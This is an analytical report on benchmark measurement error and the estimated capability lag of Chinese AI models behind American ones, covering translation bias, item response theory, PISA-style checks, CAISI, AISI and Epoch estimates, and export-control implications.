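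Suppose the model's true accuracy in Chinese is 70%, and translation errors cost it three points on average.

| Questions | Expected score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67% | 2.1 points | 62.9% to 71.1% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 0.7 points | 65.7% to 68.3% |
| 50,000 | 67% | 0.2 points | 66.6% to 67.4% |

The interval for the shortest test is wide enough to include the true figure, but the one for the longest test is very narrow and excludes it. A three-point bias is realistic, since the regression by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues implied a loss of about 4.3 points in European languages.

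Giving two models the same questions reduces the random error in comparing their scores. If model A alone solves 40 of the 500 questions and model B alone solves 25, A leads by three percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6. On separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 2.9. Translation bias also cancels out if it lowers both scores equally. If it lowers A's score by three points and B's not at all, the comparison is wrong by three points, however many questions the test has.

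### What NIST asks evaluators to report

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, its guidance on these statistics. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of a similar kind). Evaluators often report one number without saying which of the two it is.

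The two have different standard errors. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 500 questions, never solves 100, and solves the other 100 half the time, so it averages 70%.

| Standard error | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

Repeating the test averages out the model's inconsistency but does not make up for having only 500 questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as some pairs did when NIST analysed 22 frontier models.

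NIST asks evaluators to say which accuracy they are estimating, choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This approach gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also expose problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the AI models' answers.

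None of this removes translation bias. For a translated benchmark, "questions of a similar kind" would naturally mean other questions translated in the same way, with the same faults. An evaluator who follows the guidance closely could still report a narrow confidence interval around a biased score.

### Three teams and one model

The way a team runs a test can also bias the score. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

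On the school maths test GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4% (±0.5), the British team 94.8% (±0.6) and the Singaporean team 89.9%. After sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The margins of error accounted only for random error, not for mistakes like these.

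The teams differed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. Only the American team had used step-by-step reasoning, and it had spent extra time improving its prompts. This was a difference in elicitation, the prompts and settings used to get a model's best performance, so fixing bugs would not have brought the scores together.

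The American team also ran MMMLU, using worked examples in English whatever the test language. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The network suggested writing the examples in each test language, which might help the model reason more consistently. If different teams tested a Chinese and an American model, a five-point gap between them is weak evidence that one is more capable.

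The network has since published more detailed guidance under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). The document is about automated evaluations and covers elicitation experiments and debugging.

### Measurement invariance and item response theory

Even when one careful team runs both versions of a test, the questions may not work the same way in both languages. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever their group or language. Without it, test-takers with the same score may differ in ability.

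Item response theory (IRT) makes this condition precise by placing abilities and difficulties on one scale. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher and 27% if one unit lower. Because every item has its own difficulty, IRT can compare test-takers who answered different questions. CAISI uses IRT to compare American and Chinese models.

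An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one language than in the other for equally able test-takers. A single difficulty value δ then cannot describe the item in both languages.

Suppose a test has 100 items, all with difficulty 0 in English. Model A has ability 0.85 and gets about 70 right, while model B has ability 0.60 and gets about 65 right. In the Chinese version, 20 items contain a mistranslated term that raises their difficulty to 2 for A but leaves it at 0 for B, perhaps because B trained on more machine-translated Chinese. A's chance of answering each of those items correctly drops from 70% to 24%, so its expected total falls to 61, below B's 65.

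The ability estimate is the value of θ at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. If the evaluator still assumes that every item has difficulty 0, the estimate for A in Chinese is 0.44.

| Estimated ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English version | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Chinese version, faults unnoticed | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Chinese version, 20 items removed | 0.85 | 0.60 |
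| Chinese version, 20 items given difficulty 2 for both models | 0.85 | 1.04 |

If the faults go unnoticed, B overtakes A, although neither model's ability has changed. Removing the faulty items restores the correct ranking. Rating them as harder in Chinese corrects A's score but makes B's too high, because B gets credit for solving hard questions that were not hard for it.

### Anchor items

To find DIF, evaluators first have to put the two languages on the same scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in an IRT model doesn't change its predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. If evaluators analyse the English and Chinese results separately, a difficulty of 0.5 in one analysis may not mean the same as 0.5 in the other.

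Evaluators use anchor items to put the English and Chinese difficulties on the same scale. These items appear in both versions of the test, and the evaluator assumes they are equally hard in both. Suppose their average difficulty is −0.2 in the English analysis and 0.3 in the Chinese one. The Chinese scale is then 0.5 too high, so the evaluator subtracts 0.5 from every Chinese difficulty. If another item has a difficulty of 0.4 in English and 2.1 in Chinese, its corrected Chinese difficulty is 1.6, so translation has made it 1.2 harder.

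The result depends on the anchors. If translation made every item harder by 0.5, including the anchors, the correction would remove that shift, so no item would show DIF and the models would seem less able in Chinese. Formulas and computer code need little translation and might make good anchors, but they involve so little reading that they couldn't be used to distinguish weak Chinese from badly translated questions.

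### How school tests handle translation

Researchers who compare pupils across countries have dealt with this problem for decades. The best-known test is PISA, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports the latest results, but the procedures described here are from the 2022 round.

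The OECD starts with two source versions of its PISA test, in English and French. Countries have two people translate the test independently, and a third reconciles their versions. Verifiers from outside the national team, who are native speakers of the language of instruction, then check the result against the sources. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that national experts also reviewed the questions and rated 81% of the mathematics items, on average, as highly relevant to preparing pupils for life.

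OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes the statistical checks made after the test. The analysis uses an item response theory (IRT) model that gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. It treats each combination of country and language as a group.

1. The analysts start with the same difficulty and discrimination for an item in every group.
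2. For each group, they compare the share of pupils who got the item right at each level of ability with the share the model predicts.
3. If the typical gap is above 0.12, or roughly 12 percentage points, they give the item its own values for that group, provided that at least 250 of its pupils answered it.
4. If the gap is above 0.4, or the item still fits badly with its own values, they drop it for that group.

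The items that keep their common values serve as anchors. In 115 of 125 groups, more than 85% of the mathematics items kept them. The check failed for reading in Viet Nam, where about 40% of the 87 items needed their own values. The OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale and published the country's reading scores with a warning.

A change in how pupils take the test can cause a similar problem. When Jordan moved from paper to computers, the OECD had to assign new values to most of the linking items in reading and science. Its reviewers recommended comparing Jordan's scores over time only in mathematics.

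These checks find items that stand out from the rest of the test in a given language. If nearly every item were harder in that language, the checks would miss this and the pupils would look less able. School tests are also hard to compare for other reasons. Braun and Kirsch (2025), in *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts*, point out that countries differ in the share of young people enrolled in school, and that some experts worry that the growing diversity of countries has weakened comparisons.

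The International Test Commission gives more general advice in *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Of its 18 guidelines, five cover developing the adapted test, four cover confirming that it works, and the rest cover preconditions, administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. A team that publishes a benchmark straight after translating it has skipped most of these steps.

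### What carries over to language models

The steps that rely on human judgement are easy to apply to benchmarks. A government institute could afford two independent translations, a reconciler and an outside verifier for each language of a 500-question benchmark. Experts could also rate how relevant each question is, much as annotators did for Global MMLU.

Models are easier to test than pupils in some ways. Each PISA pupil answers only a small part of the test, in one language, whereas a model can answer every question in every language many times without getting tired.

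The statistical checks are much harder to apply to language models, because there may be only a few dozen frontier models to test at any one time. If about half of 250 pupils get an item right, that share has a standard error of about three points, so a 12-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 30 models, the standard error is about nine points, and a 12-point gap could easily be chance.

Models are also less independent than pupils. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, for example, so they probably fail many of the same questions. Testing ten versions of Qwen gives much less information than testing ten unrelated models.

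The usual check for differential item functioning (DIF) compares test-takers of equal ability in two groups. This matching is also difficult when the same model takes both versions of a test, because the model may really be worse at Chinese.

### Differential item functioning in translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tried to avoid these difficulties by testing many small models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They ran 102 models on the maths test MGSM in 11 languages and 103 on part of Global MMLU in seven languages.

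They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language and chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then tested each remaining item for a shift in difficulty relative to English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with a significant shift | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of shift | 1.14 units | 1.50 units |

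Among the items with a significant shift, the chance of a right answer changed by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

The shares leave out the anchor items, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. With the anchors included, roughly 36% of MGSM items and 24% of Global MMLU items shifted. Some of the MGSM shifts may come from translation mistakes that Peter and colleagues later corrected, and repeating the analysis on the corrected version would show how many.

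Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items, not whole languages, so evaluators could retranslate or remove those items. The advice is reasonable, but the method could hardly have led to a different conclusion, because the anchors remove any shift that affects a whole language.

Item difficulty was the most stable part of the IRT model. On MGSM, difficulty scored 0.54 and discrimination 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every language puts the items in the same order. PISA's model uses both, so copying it for language models would mean relying on discrimination, which is barely consistent across languages. Science and medical questions in Global MMLU kept their order of difficulty better than the others (0.65 against 0.56), perhaps because they depend less on local culture.

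The shifts changed model rankings surprisingly little. Dhar and colleagues picked the most informative half of the items using difficulties from one language, then ranked models on those items in another. For models left out of the fitting, this ranking typically had a correlation with the full-test ranking of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel to some extent, but the shifts could more easily reorder frontier models, whose scores are closer together.

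Repeating the study with frontier models on MGSM wouldn't help, because they solve nearly every question, and a question that every model solves gives almost no information about its difficulty. A harder test would have too few models per question to estimate difficulty.

Pooling similar items is more practical. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with questions about local culture. Chinese-made models gained an extra 0.70 log-odds from Chinese, and since θ and δ are also in log-odds, this gain is DIF averaged over a category of questions. Such an average can show which kinds of question favour one group of models, but bilingual readers would still have to find the individual faulty items.

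## How far Chinese frontier models are measured to lag

Evaluators often estimate in months how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. They combine a model's results on many tests into one score, then find the first leading American model that scored as well. The time between the two models' releases is the capability lag.

### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's estimates come from CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, in April 2026 and estimated its lag at about eight months.

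CAISI fitted the one-parameter IRT model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The table shows the nine benchmarks on which V4 Pro was tested. The average uses CAISI's figures and the same weights.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
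|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
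| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Average of the five domains | | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| CAISI's combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |
| Release | | April 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |

The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 93%. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's finding that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

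V4 Pro's hacking score is less reliable than it looks because CAISI ran only a subset of the puzzles and estimated the rest with the IRT model. This benchmark is also the only one in the cybersecurity domain.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

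GLM-5.2's scores are hard to tell apart from V4 Pro's, although this looks like a clear improvement. The two models were within about two points on the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that both took, and GLM-5.2 led by 39% to 32% on the hacking puzzles. CAISI had also changed the tests, leaving out ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The new analysis may have changed V4 Pro's score too. Two similar models can evidently be matched to American models released four months apart.

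The only result for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, is on cybersecurity. It comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's combined score has a wide uncertainty interval because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

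GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August, according to NIST. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that CAISI's assessment of 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Estimates from other evaluators

AISI runs its own comparisons, but only in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the simulated company network. It found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

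By December, AISI had harder simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, released in October, did about as well on three of them as an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its capabilities index, the ECI, which also draws on item response theory. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months, or 7 points. In cybersecurity, Epoch's latest figure is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

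The two cybersecurity estimates are closer than they seem, because Epoch counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). Counting from August, as the definition of lag above requires, gives a lag of roughly four to five months, which is within AISI's range.

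*How far behind are open models*, a study that used mostly Epoch's data, set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The lag was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones.

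Most of these estimates are for open-weight models in general, not Chinese models specifically, though the leading open-weight models are currently Chinese. *How far behind are open models* also analyzed Chinese open-weight models alone and got basically the same result for the period since July 2024. A Chinese developer could still have a better model that it has not released, as American developers do.

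In July, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared Kimi K3 on two indexes. One was the ECI, with a preliminary score calculated from early results. The other was the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. These are the main estimates together:

| Evaluator | What it measured | Model or group | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
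| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, counted from October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| scaling01 | ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
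| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 8 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | Best open-weight models | 4 to 6 |

All of these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at the Chinese model's current level. Estimating how long Chinese models will take to reach today's frontier requires a forecast. scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, about 11 months after its release.

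### How "3%" and "eight months" can both be true

On SMT 2025, a set of school competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. The gap between the best Chinese model and GPT-5.5 is thus three points on this test, while CAISI estimates that the same gap is eight months.

A model's lag is the time since the best model first reached the score that the trailing model has today. How many points behind that puts the trailing model depends on how fast scores on the test are rising. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 94% to 97% over eight months because models already solved nearly every question. A model that scores 94% today is then three points and eight months behind. On a new and difficult test, the best score might rise 30 points in the same eight months, so a model eight months behind would trail by 30 points.

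Percentage gaps on an index are even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but an IRT scale has an arbitrary zero point, so the gap would have been 4% if CAISI had added 10,000 to every score. The 8-point ECI gap is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, and that percentage is arbitrary for the same reason.

A gap in points can also change because the index changes. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Some of the widening is real, because the American lead grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. But the index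 also moved to a new version, which gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, and Huxiu considers this one of the causes. The January figure presumably comes from the older version, so the increase from 4 to 18 points reflects changes in both the models and the test.

### Turning an error in the score into months

Bias in a benchmark changes the measured lag only to the extent that it moves a model along the American trend. CAISI's figures allow a rough conversion from points to months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 8.5 months later. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the frontier rose 460 points in that time, or about 54 points a month.

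The rise was not steady, however:

| Stretch of the American frontier | Months | Points gained | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | about 199 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 261 | 103 |
| Both | 8.5 | about 460 | 54 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is at the bottom of the stretch where frontier scores rose more slowly, so a small correction to it changes the lag by more than the average rate suggests. An extra 100 points would put it halfway between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 and cut its lag by three months, compared with two at the average rate. CAISI reads lags from a straight trend line, which evens out this difference, so the true conversion is probably between 33 and 54 points a month. At those rates, CAISI's margin of ±28 points equals between half a month and a month.

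If a fault in the maths tests lowered a model's score in that domain from 95% to 90%, the odds of a right answer would fall from 19:1 to 9:1, a drop of about 130 points on CAISI's scale. Mathematics is one of five domains, so the combined score would fall by roughly 26 points. V4 Pro's results give a similar estimate. DeepSeek's average over the five domains is 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's, and its combined score is 460 points lower, so each percentage point of the average is worth about 23 points on the scale. A drop of five percentage points in one domain lowers the average by one. By either estimate, the fault would add 0.5 to 0.8 months to the lag.

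For mathematics, Z.ai recommends prompting GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. CAISI used this prompt and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The assessment covered four domains, so if CAISI weighted them equally, as it had before, omitting the prompt would have lowered the average by 1.25 to 2.5 points and the combined score by about 30 to 60. This would have lengthened a six-month lag by between half a month and nearly two months. The prompt may have helped mainly by making the final answer easier for the grading program to find, in which case the difference had little to do with mathematical ability.

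A given gap in Epoch's scores also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, level with GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older than Kimi K2.6. A difference of less than two ECI points can therefore change the measured lag by up to three months. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and includes every American frontier score from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Some of that uncertainty is probably common to all the models, so comparisons between them should be more precise than the interval suggests.

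The conversion from ECI points to months also goes out of date. The best ECI score rose from 150 to 159 between August 2025 and April 2026. By November it had reached 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores rose about twice as fast in the second period, so a test error of the same number of points will change a lag measured over that period by fewer months.

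### How much of the lag could come from language

CAISI's test suites are almost entirely in English and computer code. The hacking and software tests consist of working with programs, ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles, and the science and mathematics questions are in English. The GLM-5.2 assessment lists the only test in other languages, MMMLU, as a "historical benchmark", meaning that CAISI uses older models' results on it in the trend chart but doesn't run it on new models.

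CAISI ran MMMLU on earlier models, and its table for Kimi K2 Thinking allows a comparison with MMLU-Pro, a harder English test of the same kind of knowledge.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (many languages) | 87.7% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (English) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 85.5% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

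Kimi K2 Thinking scored half a point below GPT-5 on the English knowledge test and 4.5 points below it on the multilingual one, MMMLU. American models differed from each other by more than that. Testing in more languages did not help the Chinese models here, but CAISI gives only one MMMLU figure per model, so weak results in other languages could hide an advantage in Chinese. Neither knowledge test shows a gap close to the 33 points in hacking.

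DeepSeek-R1 gained about four points in physics from Chinese prompts, which gives a rough upper limit on what V4 Pro might gain. If V4 Pro gained four points in science and two in mathematics, where it already scores 96%, but none in the other three domains, its average would rise by 1.2 points and its combined score by about 30. That would shorten the lag by half a month to a month. Other Chinese models often gained less or lost points, so the best single guess for the reduction is probably closer to zero.

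Testing a model in Chinese can't show how it would have performed if it had been trained on different text. Explanations of hacking techniques are probably more plentiful in English, so a model trained on less English text might be worse at hacking. That would be a real weakness of the model, not a measurement error. The training text of V4 Pro is unknown.

### Which tests go into the suite

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. CAISI interpreted them as showing that V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. CAISI's results differ mainly because of three tests that DeepSeek did not report: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

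Without those three, V4 Pro averages 84.1% over the remaining domains, against 84.7% for Opus 4.6 and 88.9% for GPT-5.5. That would put V4 Pro almost level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's figures imply. Nearly the whole difference between the two-month and eight-month lag estimates therefore depends on whether those tests belong in the suite, and any plausible language effect is much smaller.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are worth including because models can't easily have trained on their answers. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2's questions are "semi-private", meaning that only a few outside parties may have seen them. Training on public test questions, or on many questions like them, raises a model's scores on public tests without a matching gain in ability.

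But the pattern in CAISI's table doesn't prove that DeepSeek did this. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. PortBench may be harder for any model below the frontier. The two benchmarks also differ in the kind of work they test, as well as in whether their questions are secret.

*How far behind are open models* has broader evidence, with a measured lag about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. The study suggests that developers of open models fail to filter all test questions out of their training data, or tune their models to the tests. But it has the same difficulty separating causes, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private and the difference may partly reflect the type of task. Some private tests may also favour closed models, which would make the lag look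 longer than it is. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI exposes the questions to their developers. Closed models also have more chances at a lucky early result if evaluators test more of them.

A cleaner experiment would compare scores on public questions with scores on new, unpublished questions of the same type and difficulty. If Chinese models' scores fell more than American models' on the new questions, contamination or tuning would be the likely reason. If both groups' scores fell equally, the lag on PortBench would reflect a real weakness in long programming tasks.

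Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Moonshot AI reported 35 for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or agent tasks and none that tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Kimi K3 seemed less than two months behind on that index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models, but the ECI still depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

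A fixed set of benchmarks is unlikely to stay fair for long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models with one set is a mistake. CAISI's maths tests seem outdated. The three frontier models in the table above scored between 92% and 100% on them, so although mathematics carries a fifth of the weight, it accounts for almost none of the difference between the models.

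Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also explain why the lag varies by test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's weak hacking results with an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot AI had distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation could plausibly pass on everyday programming skill better than hacking skill, because American developers try to keep users from drawing hacking skill out of their models. The weak results are consistent with distillation, but also with Moonshot having put less effort into hacking.

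### How evaluators run the models

*How far behind are open models* warns that evaluators often keep their test questions private by using outside hosting companies, and that small faults in how these companies run open-weight models can lower the models' scores. This would make the measured lag longer on private tests, which is where it looks longest.

CAISI avoids outside hosts by running the models on rented servers with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2 it used parameters compressed from 16 bits each to 8, because Z.ai appears to serve that version itself. To check for mistakes, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. That is a sensible check, but both tests consist of single questions, so it could miss a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of steps. The Chinese models trail most on tests that require this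 kind of work.

Token limits could also affect the measured lag. CAISI allows each attempt a million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half that on SWE-Bench. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less. A model that reasons at length could therefore score lower, though the tokenizer probably makes little difference for code. AISI tested the effect of the limit on its short hacking tasks by raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same American models.

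AISI also says that its setup probably slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to improve their prompts or tools. At least in mathematics, a better prompt can make a difference of five to ten per cent, as it did for GLM-5.2.

The American models also get some help, because CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the outer layer of safeguards that blocks some requests from the public. This is the right choice for finding the most a model can do, but it means CAISI's hacking results compare a model anyone can download with versions of American models that the public can't use.

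Even the same evaluator's results vary between runs. CAISI's assessment of 8 July scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and its joint assessment with AISI two weeks later scored the model at 24%. The difference of about 2.6 points is roughly a third of the 8-point lead that the second assessment reports for Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2.

### Criticism of CAISI and its replies

CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the department that administers export controls on chips. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The best American model did lead on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, but the large gaps, of more than 20% of tasks, were in software and hacking.

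CAISI says it committed to its test suite for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which would rule out choosing tests after the fact because Chinese models did badly on them. The suite could still happen to emphasize what American developers work on most. Outsiders also cannot check the most important test, PortBench, because it is secret. When CAISI published the V4 Pro results, it promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its statistical method.

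Other evaluators find CAISI's figures awkward to reuse because the settings differ. CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other people's, and on ARC-AGI-2 it averages over tasks instead of following the official scoring. A reader of *How far behind are open models* found that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on ARC-AGI-2 in CAISI's results and about 69% officially, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 85%. Comparing CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek with the official scores for the American models would therefore add about six points to the gap because of the scoring method alone. Within CAISI's own table, all the models were at least scored the same way.

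An independent team's results are better evidence of CAISI's fairness than CAISI's own assurances. AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability with its own short tasks and, like CAISI, matched it to Claude Opus 4.6, which gives the same lag of about four months. The two institutes work together and Britain is an American ally, but AISI used different tests, and its blog post was mostly about the gap narrowing. Nobody has published a comparable check of CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro, which depends much more on CAISI's choice of tests.

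## What measurement error does to export-control decisions

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the main ones under a 2018 law. Its chip rules are based on measurements of chips rather than models, so no benchmark score decides whether a shipment can leave the country. Scores matter when politicians argue about whether the controls work, and since June 2026 they have also mattered more directly, because the government has begun to restrict models based on their capabilities.

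### What the rules measure

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Under a rule from October 2023, a chip that reaches 4,800 falls into the most restricted category, 3A090.a, and so do some slower chips with high performance per unit of area.

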